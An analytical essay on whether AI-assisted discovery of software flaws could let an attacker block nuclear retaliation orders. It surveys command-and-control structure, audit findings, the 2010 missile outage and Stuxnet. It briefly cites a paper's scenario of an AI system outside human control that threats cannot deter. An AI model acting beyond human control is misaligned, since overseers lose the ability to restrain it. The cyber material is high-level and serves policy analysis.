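# Could AI-enabled cyberattack undermine nuclear deterrence? The technical and political arguments

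## How nuclear deterrence depends on a working chain of command

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking by making it expect unacceptable nuclear retaliation. That expectation must hold even for a surprise attack. If a state could fire its weapons only before the enemy's missiles landed, an enemy confident of landing them first would have little to fear. Strategists therefore emphasize second-strike capability most, meaning a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A disarming first strike, which some authors call a "splendid first strike", aims to leave the victim unable to retaliate.

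Deterrence limits how far nuclear powers can push one another, though they still compete. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the example of Russia in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast. The American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's and American conventional forces are far stronger, but the United States has limited leverage over Russia because Russia's leaders can raise the risk of nuclear war over issues they care about enough. To keep that threat believable, states go to great lengths to make their weapons hard to destroy. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China also move missiles around on large trucks.

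Surviving weapons are of no use, however, if nobody can order their launch. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, name three ways to defeat a second strike. An attacker could destroy the weapons, which means finding every silo, truck and submarine. It could block the order to use them by disabling the networks that support the decision and carry it to the forces. Or it could intercept the missiles after launch. AI-enabled cyberattack mainly concerns the second method, although an attacker might well combine all three.

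American planning arithmetic helps to explain why blocking the order is a tempting idea. In Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's public handbook on nuclear weapons, the probability that a weapon arrives at its target is

PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

where WSR is the reliability of the weapon and its delivery system, PLS the probability that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and PTP the probability that it gets through the enemy's defences. Destroying weapons on the ground lowers PLS, and missile defence lowers PTP. The formula has no term for the arrival of the order. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each factor is 0.9. PA is then about 0.73, and of a hundred weapons some 73 should arrive. Now add a fourth factor, a one-in-two chance that the launch order gets out at all. The average falls to about 36, but 36 is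 not a likely result. Either the order gets out and about 73 weapons arrive, or it does not and none do. Losing a silo costs the defender one missile, whereas losing the order costs it every missile that was waiting for one. Real command systems soften this by keeping separate links to separate forces, so a partial failure is more plausible than a total one.

### One retaliation order, step by step

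Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that warn of attack and carry launch orders. The American version is the best documented. Lalwani counts more than 150 different systems in it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites "what some estimate as 250" ground, space and airborne systems, while the May 2025 edition gave 204. An increase of 46 systems in eight months is hard to believe, so the change probably reflects what people chose to count. The boundary is blurred in any case. John Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems and that a staggering number of other military networks feed into the nuclear ones or could do so.

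A retaliation order passes through this apparatus in five steps.

The first step is detecting a launch. Infrared satellites look for the intense heat a ballistic missile gives off while its engines burn. According to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, the satellites register a launch within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Time is short, since a land-based missile takes less than thirty minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. Detection requires working satellites, ground stations that can receive their data, radars with power, and software that can tell a missile from other sources of heat.

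Analysts then judge what the sensors have found. The Department of Defense divides this work into surveillance (collecting the reports), correlation (combining them with one another and with intelligence), warning (checking their validity, partly through voice calls to the sensor sites) and assessment (estimating how likely it is that an attack is in progress). The assessment for North America depends on the sensor data and the judgement of one officer, the commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command. As a safeguard, analysts look for two independent sources that use different physical principles, typically infrared satellites and radar, because a fault or forgery in one should not match the other. This safeguard is weaker in the first minutes, when only the satellites could have detected a launch. The whole process requires working data links, displays and telephone lines,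 and uncorrupted software in the machines that combine the reports.

The third step is the President's decision. An emergency conference connects the President with the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. The President alone decides, a rule that the National Security Council adopted in 1948 and the Pentagon reaffirmed in 2024 (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). The President may ask for advice but does not need the agreement of the military or Congress, and the advisers must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020) on the command of nuclear forces. This step requires a working voice connection, a President who is alive and within reach of it, and a picture of events accurate enough to act on.

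How much time the President has depends on the plan. Shanahan notes that it may shrink to minutes under launch on warning, the option of firing before the enemy's warheads land, while in other circumstances leaders may have days or weeks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* describes a dispute over launch on warning. Some experts think that giving one person only a few minutes to decide is the greatest source of miscalculation. Defenders of the current posture answer that the United States has forces that would survive an attack and that nothing obliges a President to launch on a warning. The dispute matters for cyberattack too, because a state that relies on firing early needs its sensors and analysts to be right the first time. A state prepared to wait can do without much of the first two steps, since nuclear explosions on its territory are evidence enough.

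Once the President has decided, officers must verify the order and send it on. The President carries authorization codes to prove their identity. The launch instruction then goes out as an emergency action message, a short coded order to silos, bombers and submarines. It can travel by land line, undersea cable, satellite or radio, and aircraft can take over if the command centres on the ground are destroyed. One of the large E-4B command planes stays ready to take off within minutes, and the smaller E-6B can relay orders to all three kinds of force. The Department of Defense expects some of these links to work through the effects of nuclear explosions and others to drop out for minutes or hours. It calls the minimum set that must keep the President and designated commanders connected whatever happens the "thin-line". For the order to get through, at least one path to each force must stay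 open, and the message must arrive unaltered with codes that the receivers will accept.

In the last step, the crews receive the message, check it and launch. If the underground control centres for the silo-based missiles are out of action, the E-6B can launch those missiles from the air. Even after launch, the warhead will not detonate without two separate signals. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a switch that operates only on a particular pattern of electrical pulses, which the weapon does not store and a person must enter. A second switch usually operates only if there is evidence that the warhead is on its proper flight path. A nuclear strike therefore depends on the receivers, crews, launch equipment, missile and warhead electronics all working.

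Retaliation depends on five steps in sequence, so a complete failure at any one of them can stop it. Most of the equipment at each step has backups, with several sensors, command posts and communication links, so a complete failure is hard to cause. The main exception is the President, whose only backup is a lawful successor. Some states have arrangements for retaliating even after their leaders are lost, which makes retaliation less dependent on the middle steps.

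### The always/never requirement

The Department of Defense holds that a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President authorizes it, and must never detonate in any other circumstances. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a study of American NC3, calls the first requirement positive control (weapons can always be used exactly as ordered) and the second negative control (they can never be used without explicit presidential authorization). The command system as a whole must likewise transmit proper orders and block improper ones.

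Cortino and Murphy describe these two outcomes as in opposition. For example, the warhead switch that waits for a pattern of pulses locks itself if it receives the wrong one. This protects very well against lightning, fire and meddling, but a garbled signal can also disable a weapon that the President did want to use. Safety and reliability requirements also compete for space and weight. Designers trade some safety features against performance, so not every American warhead type has all the available ones. A less sensitive explosive, for instance, is heavier and bulkier than the ordinary kind and does not suit every design. All types must still meet the same numerical limits, including a chance of no more than one in a billion that a weapon detonates prematurely over its lifetime under normal conditions.

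Procedures have the same problem. Codes that only the President holds keep impostors from giving orders, but a President can lose them. According to Knight-Boyle, after the assassination attempt on Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the code card in a pocket, and the FBI later recovered it from the trash. Backup command posts and extra radio links make a proper order more likely to arrive, but each is another place from which a false order might come.

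This tension also exists in computer security. *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (Avin and Amadae, 2019) restates the requirement as a security policy under which authorized personnel can always detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and can always launch that response, and unauthorized personnel can never launch. An intruder who wants to disarm a state attacks the "always" half, while one who wants to cause an accidental war, or blunders into causing one, attacks the "never" half. The defender cannot simply reinforce both, because protecting one can weaken the other. For example, an operator who suspects that a communications link has been compromised can shut it down, which keeps out false orders but also removes one path for real ones.

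### The vocabulary of a cyberattack

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner did not intend. For example, a program that receives messages might set aside room for a hundred characters but never check the length. A longer message spills over into neighbouring memory, and a carefully built one can place the attacker's own instructions there. An exploit is any input or piece of code, such as that message, that takes advantage of a vulnerability to seize control of a system or disrupt it.

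A patch is a change to the software that removes a flaw. It protects only the machines that have it installed, and in a nuclear system someone must first check that it does not break anything a launch order depends on. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that has no patch because the defender does not yet know about it and so has had zero days to fix it. An attacker can exploit the flaw only until the defender finds and patches it, and the attacker may not know when that has happened.

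Attackers and defenders search for flaws in much the same ways. They can read the source code, which is the program as its developers wrote it, or work backwards from the finished program to learn how it operates. Even without access to the code, they can feed a system enormous numbers of inputs and watch for one that makes it misbehave, a technique called fuzzing.

Besides repairing flaws, a defender can make them harder to reach by giving a system fewer functions and inputs. This shrinks its attack surface, the set of points where an outsider can interact with it. The most drastic measure is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from any network. An air gap leaves flaws in place but forces the attacker to get physical access, perhaps through an insider, a maintenance laptop or a component tampered with before delivery. Many older nuclear systems had something close to this protection,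 but modernization is eroding it.

Avin and Amadae caution that no computer system should be considered perfectly secure. Security measures make an attack harder and riskier until it becomes impractical under most expected conditions. Assurance can be very strong in narrow domains, because good cryptography can take an astronomical amount of computing power to break. Nobody can currently offer such strong assurance for a whole nuclear command system, including its suppliers, satellites, contractors and staff.

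## The claim that AI-enabled cyberattack could defeat deterrence

Nuclear powers rely on command systems that nobody can prove secure, and people worried about hackers long before modern AI. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a teenager stumbles into a Pentagon computer and starts a simulation that looks like the prelude to a nuclear war. Jacquelyn Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* credits the film with prompting Ronald Reagan to start the Defense Department's first study of its cyber vulnerabilities. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) argued that hacking an opponent's nuclear weapons or command system during a nuclear standoff would undermine deterrence and make war more likely. The paper presented this as an exception to its general view that people exaggerated cyberwar.

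AI matters to the argument because it could make software flaws easier to find. In the strongest form of the claim, a state uses a very capable AI system to search the software in a rival's satellites, radios, command centres and suppliers. The system finds zero-day vulnerabilities faster than the rival can repair them, and the attacker uses some of them to get in and stay hidden. In a crisis, the attacker cuts communication between the rival's leader and the rival's forces. Missiles that need an order to launch then stay where they are, so the attacker can strike first, or threaten to and get its way. A rival that suspects any of this may launch early, even if its systems are intact.

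The writers who come closest to this claim each assert only part of it, usually with heavy qualifications.

### What its proponents assert

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said was unusually good at finding zero-day vulnerabilities in browsers and operating systems. Thomas Fraise, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen and Sciences Po, wrote afterward that nuclear policy is a series of bets on the distant future. States bet that fear of retaliation will always stop an attacker, and that they will always have the skill and luck to prevent accidents. Fraise argues that they also bet, though they rarely say so, that their complex and highly digital arsenals contain no flaw an enemy could use to disable them. He thinks Mythos shows how much the conditions of that bet can change over the long term.

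Fraise concludes that we do not know whether someone might one day hack the French arsenal, or one aimed at France, but that the scenario is plausible and may be getting more likely. He cites James Gosler, who used to run computer security for American nuclear systems at Sandia National Laboratories. Gosler says that since the 1980s the electronics inside the weapons have been too complex for anyone to state that all their microcontrollers are invulnerable. Fraise adds that this does not mean flaws exist, only that nobody can know. He also notes that Anthropic has an interest in exaggerating its results, so he rests his case on the general trend in AI rather than on one model. In one of his examples, an American command centre lost contact with some fifty missiles for about an hour in 2010, and he suggests that an adversary could exploit such failures. According to Herbert Lin's *Cyber Risk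 Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), the cause was an improperly installed circuit card. The episode is good evidence that one fault can cut off many missiles at once, but not that a hacker could produce the fault.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discusses deterrence in a part of the essay where his main fear is that one state will use AI to dominate the others. He considers the objection that a threatened country could always answer with nuclear weapons, but is "not totally sure we can be confident in the nuclear deterrent" against what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter, meaning a vast number of AI systems that each outperform the best human experts. These systems might find and strike submarines, run influence operations against the people who operate nuclear weapons infrastructure, or launch a cyberattack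 on the satellites that detect missile launches. He grants that none of this may be feasible but says the stakes are too high to take the risk. More broadly, he thinks AI of this power may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century, as Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

Only the satellite example is a cyberattack, and alone it would not defeat a second strike, since a state with submarines safely at sea does not need to fire on early warning. The attack would be much more serious if the attacker had also found the submarines, because the state could then no longer count on them to survive a first strike.

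OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026) is more cautious still. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures in American national security and set out the technical questions they thought mattered most, including the open question of how far AI will lower the cost of cyberattacks. Their main example of a threat to deterrence is faster progress in detecting submarines. They come closest to discussing an attack on nuclear command when they say that if AI helped someone break the encryption on communications, the risks of forged messages, misperception and escalation would rise. They explicitly avoid predicting timelines or what AI will eventually be able to do.

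Pruet was more direct in an earlier paper with two colleagues from Los Alamos, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) list new ways of disrupting command and control among the nuclear threats that AI might produce. They distinguish four ways deterrence could fail: a breakthrough could prevent the United States from responding, an attacker could become impossible to identify, a crisis could escalate too fast, or the opponent could be an AI system outside human control that threats do not deter. On the first, they write that it is unclear whether any credible modification would protect present systems against weaknesses that AI finds. To the best of their knowledge, AI has not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they add that another country would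 keep one secret.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that states should not race to build AI that matches the best humans at every mental task, partly because AI development "could undermine" mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. They describe three routes: swarms of autonomous weapons, AI that locates nuclear forces, and AI that speeds up or distorts military decisions. None of these involves hacking the command network, although autonomous weapons might physically attack it, and an adversary might manipulate an AI system that advises commanders. Their most useful point is that merely appearing to have such a capability might be enough to undermine deterrence. But they doubt that a state could easily get far enough ahead in AI to overcome its rivals' deterrents, since the rivals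 could steal its models or sabotage its datacenters.

### Four outcomes under one name

"Hacking the nuclear deterrent" can mean several things. In *Hacking The Bomb*, Andrew Futter asks separately whether hackers could cause a launch, prevent one, or trick decision makers into a fatal mistake. For deterrence, it helps to distinguish four outcomes and match them to the two halves of the always/never requirement.

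| Outcome | What happens | Which half fails |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked retaliation | No valid order reaches the forces, or the weapons do not respond to it | Always |
| Delayed retaliation | The order arrives late, or reaches only some of the forces | Always, in part |
| Injected warning or order | Leaders see an attack that is not happening, or crews receive a forged order | Never |
| Doubt without damage | Everything works, but leaders no longer trust it | Neither, strictly |

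A cyberattack effectively disarms an opponent only if it blocks retaliation. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* gives two ways to do this, by disconnecting the sensors that detect an attack or by disabling the commands that trigger the counterattack. Disabling the commands would block retaliation much more completely, for the same reason as with Amodei's satellites.

The harm from a delay depends on the weapon. Half an hour is long enough for an incoming strike to destroy a silo-based missile before it launches, but a delay of several hours for a submarine on patrol barely changes the retaliation the enemy should expect. Fraise also considers a case in which the order reaches only part of the force, so the response is smaller than the leader intended. Whether that weakens deterrence depends on how much damage the weapons that received the order could do, which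 for a large arsenal would still be enormous.

Injection is the outcome that *WarGames* made famous. A forged launch order plainly violates the "never" half. A false warning is harder to classify. If it persuades a President to retaliate, the order is genuine, the codes are correct and every safeguard against unauthorized use works as designed, but the rule has failed in its purpose. An intruder with the same access could also hide a real attack from analysts, which would violate the "always" half. A state that wants to escape retaliation has little reason to fake an attack, because the likely result is missiles landing on its own cities. Injection is therefore mainly a path to accidental war, or a tool for someone who wants other countries to fight.

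Doubt can arise without a successful attack. Fraise imagines a large cyberattack by a group with no state behind it that leads a government to think a nuclear rival is going after its arsenal. The danger grows with entanglement, the use of the same systems for nuclear and conventional operations, because an intrusion meant to help in a conventional war can look like preparation for a nuclear one. James Acton (2020), a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, warned that cyber warfare increases the risk of conventional wars turning nuclear inadvertently. Schneider concludes that attacks on trust in data are the most dangerous kind for escalation. Doubt alone does not violate the requirement that weapons work when ordered and not otherwise, but leaders who are unsure of one half may damage the other. For instance, a government that fears it will soon lose contact with its forces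 might loosen the controls on launching them.

### The argument in five premises

To get from a clever AI system to a failure of deterrence, someone has to accept five premises:

1. Nuclear systems contain flaws that an attacker could exploit.
2. AI can find those flaws and use them.
3. Defenders will not close them in time.
4. An attacker could be confident enough of success to rely on it.
5. Leaders would then strike, coerce or panic.

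Premise 1 is easy to accept in a weak form, because almost all complex software has flaws. But the argument requires that an attacker can reach those flaws and that they could affect a launch order. Lin reported in 2021 that many senior American officers considered the cyber threat to the existing command system "fairly minimal", because its hardwired links kept it largely separate from other networks. He also expected parts of the modernization programme to increase the risks.

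Generous and colleagues make the best general argument for premise 2. When a state can easily check whether an attempt has worked, it can have AI make an enormous number of attempts, and it needs only one success. Attempts on ordinary software are easy to check, since an attacker can run its own copy of a web browser and try thousands of exploits against it. Attempts on a nuclear command network are much harder to check, because the attacker has no copy to practise on. After breaking in, the attacker would also have to control the system without being detected. Lindsay, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), judged that the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command systems and covertly controlling them "cannot be overstated". He wrote that before the current generation of AI, so he was judging the size of the obstacle, not whether AI can overcome it. Measured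 results from Mythos and later models are direct evidence about attacks on browsers, but only indirect evidence about attacks on nuclear command networks.

Premise 3 is about speed, and the slow pace of nuclear engineering favours the attacker. Generous and colleagues note that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Software on a ground computer is quicker to fix, though engineers must still test each repair.

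Despite his remark about satellites, Amodei sees at least some hope that cyber defence can keep up with AI-led attack, and perhaps outpace it, given enough investment. In a footnote, he reconciles this hope with his fears about powerful states by arguing that attack and defence may be balanced as technologies, but a country facing the world's most powerful AI could still be unable to defend itself. On this view, premise 3 may be true between a leader and a laggard but false between two states with similar AI. He also worries that a lead could grow, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about large leads therefore also apply to premise 3.

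Premise 4 concerns what the attacker believes. Deterrence depends on an adversary's expectations, so a flaw that nobody has discovered does not weaken it. If a hidden bug would stop every launch order a country sends, its retaliation would fail, but deterrence would hold because its enemies would be as frightened as before. Deterrence could also fail when the system is sound, if an enemy wrongly believes it has disabled the system, and the retaliation would still arrive. An attacker therefore needs to know that its access will work when it attacks, and must be willing to risk its own cities on that. Amodei lists methods that an attacker might use but does not explain how the attacker could be sure they had worked.

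Premise 5 combines reactions by the attacker and the defender. The attacker might strike or coerce, but neither makes sense without the confidence described in premise 4. The defender might panic even if no one has that confidence. Whatever the rival actually knows, a government has a reason to consider launching early if it believes that its systems have flaws, that the rival's AI can find them and that repairs will come too late. Strategists call this use-or-lose pressure.

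Schneider divides the dangers in a similar way. She associates deliberate nuclear use with certainty, either an attacker's certainty about its access or a defender's strong belief that it is losing control of its forces, and inadvertent use with uncertainty. She sharply criticizes much of the research in this field, which she thinks rests on unfounded hypotheses about what cyber capabilities can do (in effect, premise 2) and how nuclear decision-makers would respond (premise 5). Studies of real cyber operations, war games and survey experiments provide some evidence against premise 5, since they have found no link between cyber operations and more violent crises. But these studies concern cyber conflict in general, and Schneider treats applying their findings to nuclear weapons as a further step in the argument.

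### Where the two replies part company

The technical reply is that premise 3 is false. AI that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for the system's owner, who can look first and has the source code. This reply is consistent with the claims that nuclear systems have flaws and that AI is very good at finding them, and the second claim would strengthen it.

People who make the political reply reject premises 4 and 5. They argue that no leader would trust a cyberattack enough to risk their country on it, and that leaders on the other side would not launch on suspicion alone. Deterrence would therefore survive as long as humans keep meaningful control, which means that human judgement actually decides nuclear use, with the time and information to do so. They can accept that the defenders have failed to repair their software in time.

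Either reply could therefore succeed even if the other fails, and either would block the route to a deliberate attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks each of the five premises is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it. The probability that all five hold is then about 33 percent. If the technical reply persuades the reader to lower premise 3 to 20 percent, the total falls to about 8 percent. Lowering premise 4 to 20 percent instead has the same effect.

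The arithmetic covers only the route to deterrence failure that depends on a confident attacker. Panic could cause failure without premise 4, so half of the political reply does not apply to it, and the other half relies on the hope that frightened leaders will stay calm. The technical reply does not rule out panic either. Engineers might repair every important flaw in a nuclear command system, but they cannot prove that they have done so, and a leader who does not believe them is in much the same position as one whose system is still flawed.

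## Where nuclear forces are exposed to cyberattack

Premise 1 requires flaws that an outsider can reach and that matter to a launch order, and such flaws could be in many places. In The Diplomat's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), Herbert Lin of Stanford University defines the nuclear enterprise as everything that involves nuclear weapons, from their design and delivery systems to communications, planning and operations. Nearly all the public evidence is American, because American auditors publish some of what they find.

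### What official testers and auditors found

The broadest official assessment is *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), an 18-month study by a 24-member task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. The task force concluded that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from a sophisticated opponent. Small teams of Pentagon testers, using tools anyone could download, disrupted military exercises so badly that organisers typically had to restart them without the intrusion.

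The task force had less to report about nuclear forces. It wrote that nobody had assessed most nuclear systems from end to end against the most capable attackers, though a 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the question for land-based missiles. This finding describes the situation in 2012 and does not show that an attacker could get in.

The task force also sorted attackers by ability. The weakest use known flaws, and better-funded ones discover new flaws. The most capable, which it took to be a few states such as the United States, China and Russia, can spend billions of dollars and several years creating flaws in well-protected systems. The task force thought American deterrence would remain viable "only because" so few states could do this, those states had much to lose, and the United States could work out who was behind an attack on that scale. An AI system that finds new flaws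 could give a weak attacker the abilities of the middle group. To match the most capable group, the attacker would also need an insider, a tampered component or some other route into protected equipment.

In 2018 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined weapons more directly. *DOD Weapon Systems Vulnerable to Cyber Threats, GAO Reports* (Security Today, 2018) says the GAO found that Pentagon testers with fairly simple tools could take control of weapon systems under development and mostly go unnoticed, although programme officials believed their systems were secure. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2021) describes some of the tests. In one case, testers needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control. They watched operators' screens in real time and once displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters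 to continue. Staff sometimes detected the testers but did nothing.

These tests covered American weapons in general, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether any of the systems carried nuclear weapons. One detail in Lin's list is especially relevant to nuclear forces. Security measures on one system kept out remote users but not insiders or people nearby. A nuclear system may well be harder to break into than the average weapon, but perhaps mostly for remote attackers.

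The more recent evidence mainly concerns late or missing checks. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that fewer major programmes than a year earlier completed cybersecurity assessments before the relevant milestones. Only four of 19 programmes on a faster acquisition track had done the recommended assessments or planned to do them in time. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts in 2025 reduced the capacity of the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing for 173 weapon programmes. In January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) announced an audit of what the department is doing about cybersecurity risks in its high-risk NC3 systems.

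### Early-warning sensors and satellites

A warning satellite sends its data to a ground station, where software processes it before any officer sees it. The ground computers are probably easier to reach than the satellite. Lin notes that a glitch or an intrusion could produce a false warning of attack, and that a cyberattack could prevent the system from warning of a real one.

An intruder could inject false data into an early-warning system to create a false warning. A convincing one would have to appear in both the infrared and the radar data, unless the intruder could alter the software that combines them. Hiding a real attack could delay retaliation, or block part of it if the state relies on launch on warning. Discovering either kind of tampering would cast doubt on the warning data. Lin adds that American early-warning satellites also serve conventional missions, so a rival might attack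 them for reasons unrelated to nuclear war.

### Communication links and the fifty missiles of 2010

Lin's list also includes an attack or glitch that disconnects the national leadership from the nuclear forces. Cutting one link would delay an order or keep it from part of the force. To block retaliation, an attacker would have to cut every path to every surviving force. Forging an order is harder still, because the receivers check its codes. Lin also mentions the communications that rival governments use in a crisis. Losing those would not prevent retaliation, but it would make a false alarm harder to clear up.

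The number of backup paths may overstate how safe the links are. One warhead is unlikely to destroy two radio stations that are far apart, but one exploit might disable both if they run the same software. The Defense Science Board noted that survivability traditionally meant that the forces and their command system could withstand a massive nuclear strike and then retaliate, and it proposed extending the term to cover a high-end cyberattack.

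The best-known case of a link failing occurred at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming in 2010. On 23 October, a launch control centre lost communication with 50 Minuteman III missiles for about 45 minutes, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). The missiles made up a ninth of the American land-based force.

The first explanations varied. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported a fault in the underground cable system between the control centres and the silos. Air Force spokesman John Thomas soon pointed to a faulty circuit board. Pessin (2010), in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*, reported that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s. Thomas told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the control centres regularly query each missile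 about its condition. One bad part could affect so many missiles because the queries fell out of step and jammed the channel, like fifty people talking at once on one walkie-talkie frequency.

Technicians then tried to reproduce the fault. Thomas told the Taipei Times (2010) that the cause might be the part itself, how it was installed or how it was queried. Lin later attributed the fault to an improperly installed circuit card, which fits the installation explanation. The incident was an equipment failure, not a hack. Troops who inspected the sites found no damage or sabotage, and officials saw no sign of hacking.

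The Air Force also said it never lost the ability to launch the missiles, which is plausible given the airborne backup. Even without that backup, a 45-minute outage during an attack would have delayed or reduced retaliation without affecting the submarines and bombers.

The episode still shows that a badly timed stream of routine messages can tie up a channel that 50 missiles share, and an intruder able to send such messages could in principle do the same. It also shows how long a diagnosis can take. The crews isolated the trouble within the hour, but engineers were still testing explanations days later. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon*, the White House received a briefing three days after the failure. In a crisis, a president would want to know within minutes whether a rival had caused such a failure.

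### Planning, maintenance and design software

Some of the software that matters never handles launch orders. Lin writes that corrupted data in nuclear planning could lead to worse outcomes than the planners intended, which for retaliation means a smaller or misdirected response. Maintenance software matters mainly as a way for attackers to reach isolated machines, because a technician's laptop may be the only computer that ever connects to one.

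The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so its laboratories rely heavily on computer simulation to judge whether ageing warheads still work. Lin warns that corrupted simulation codes or databases could degrade confidence in the stockpile or make people more confident than they should be. In the first case, the attack would create doubt without damaging any warheads. Overconfidence could hide a real defect, but it would not weaken deterrence unless an enemy knew about the defect.

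### Suppliers

Military electronics contain commercial chips, many made abroad, and the Defense Science Board reported that counterfeit parts were widespread in Pentagon systems. Deliberately altered parts are extremely hard to find. The Board's example is the Gunman case, in which Soviet intelligence, starting in the late 1970s, collected every keystroke from 16 typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. The Americans found out only because a friendly intelligence service tipped them off.

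A supplier can also leak information. In September 2022, the GAO found that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, had "little assurance" that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information. In July 2025, a foreign intruder broke into the NNSA's Kansas City plant through flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint document-sharing software. According to ExecutiveBiz, the plant makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear components for the American stockpile. The Energy Department said the breach affected very few systems, which it had restored. Quartz's *A Microsoft software flaw gave hackers access to the U.S. nuclear weapons agency* adds that the intruders reportedly took no classified or sensitive data. The break-in is evidence that an office network at a weapons plant was vulnerable, but it provides little evidence about the warheads themselves.

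Stolen designs would still help an attacker who has no copy of the target system to practise on. The Defense Science Board said that the Pentagon and its contractors had already lost staggering amounts of design information, including which processes are automated and which a person controls.

Supplier attacks could produce any of the four outcomes. They are also one of the few plausible ways to block retaliation across a whole force, since a backup does not help if it contains the same compromised component. But the attacker would have to get the component into the right equipment years ahead, keep it hidden through testing and trigger it when needed.

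### The weapons, and the view that nobody can hack them

The weapons and the vehicles that carry them are old. In 2026 testimony for Air Force Global Strike Command, Davis told the Senate that the Minuteman III had been on alert for 55 years and the B-52H bomber in service for 64. Some people argue that this age protects the weapons because they are not connected to any network and nobody can hack them directly.

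Evidence for this view comes from a 2023 GAO report, quoted in the trade publication ExecutiveGov, in which NNSA officials say that current weapons "generally contain little IT that is at risk" because they are old and rely on older technology. Together with the warhead switches described earlier, this makes a remotely triggered detonation very unlikely and makes it hard for a remote attacker in another country to disable many warheads at once.

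But the officials were describing preliminary reviews. The same report, GAO's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2023), found that the NNSA was still in the early stages of identifying cyber risks to specific weapons and manufacturing equipment. The argument also covers only the weapon, and an attacker who disables the link or deceives the person giving the order does not need access to the missile.

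Investigators who assume that hacking is impossible can also miss a real attack. emptywheel's *We've Never Lost Complete Command and Control and Functionality of 50 ICBMs* (2010) reproduces an early news account of the Wyoming failure, according to which the military did not suspect malicious actors because it was "next to impossible" to hack the systems. emptywheel was sceptical of reassurance from officials who did not yet know how they had lost contact. The officials turned out to be right that hacking was not the cause, but their belief that it was nearly impossible was a weak reason to rule it out.

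### Why an air gap is not a guarantee

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, is the standard example of an attack on machines with no internet connection. It targeted the small industrial computers, called controllers, that regulated centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. The worm spread on USB drives and across local networks, using several zero-day vulnerabilities in Windows, and eventually reached computers that engineers used to program the controllers.

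Stuxnet checked whether the equipment attached to each machine matched its target, and did no harm if there was no match. When it found a match, it changed the controllers' instructions so that the centrifuges spun at damaging speeds, and hid the changes from the plant's staff. Outside analysts estimate that it destroyed about a thousand centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility.

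The American military had a similar experience in 2008, when someone inserted an infected flash drive and caused a significant breach of the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the Defense Science Board. In both cases, the networks were officially air-gapped, but people still had to carry files across the gap to do their jobs.

Stuxnet showed that an attacker can cross an air gap and cause physical damage, but it has serious limits as a model for disarming a nuclear power. Its designers needed detailed knowledge of one plant, Natanz, and the damage built up over months. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept enriching uranium. The worm also spread to computers far beyond Natanz, which is how outsiders discovered it. An attack on a nuclear force would have to work at a chosen moment, against many sites, without being noticed beforehand.

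### What modernization changes

The protection that comes from age is temporary. Gebara (2026) told Congress that the Air Force is replacing its nuclear equipment comprehensively, from delivery platforms to the command and communications architecture. Old equipment offers attackers few ways in, and few outsiders understand it. But it may also lack modern encryption and good logs of who did what, and its owners may struggle to find spare parts or anyone who can repair the software. New equipment can solve these problems, but it can also have many more functions, suppliers and connections.

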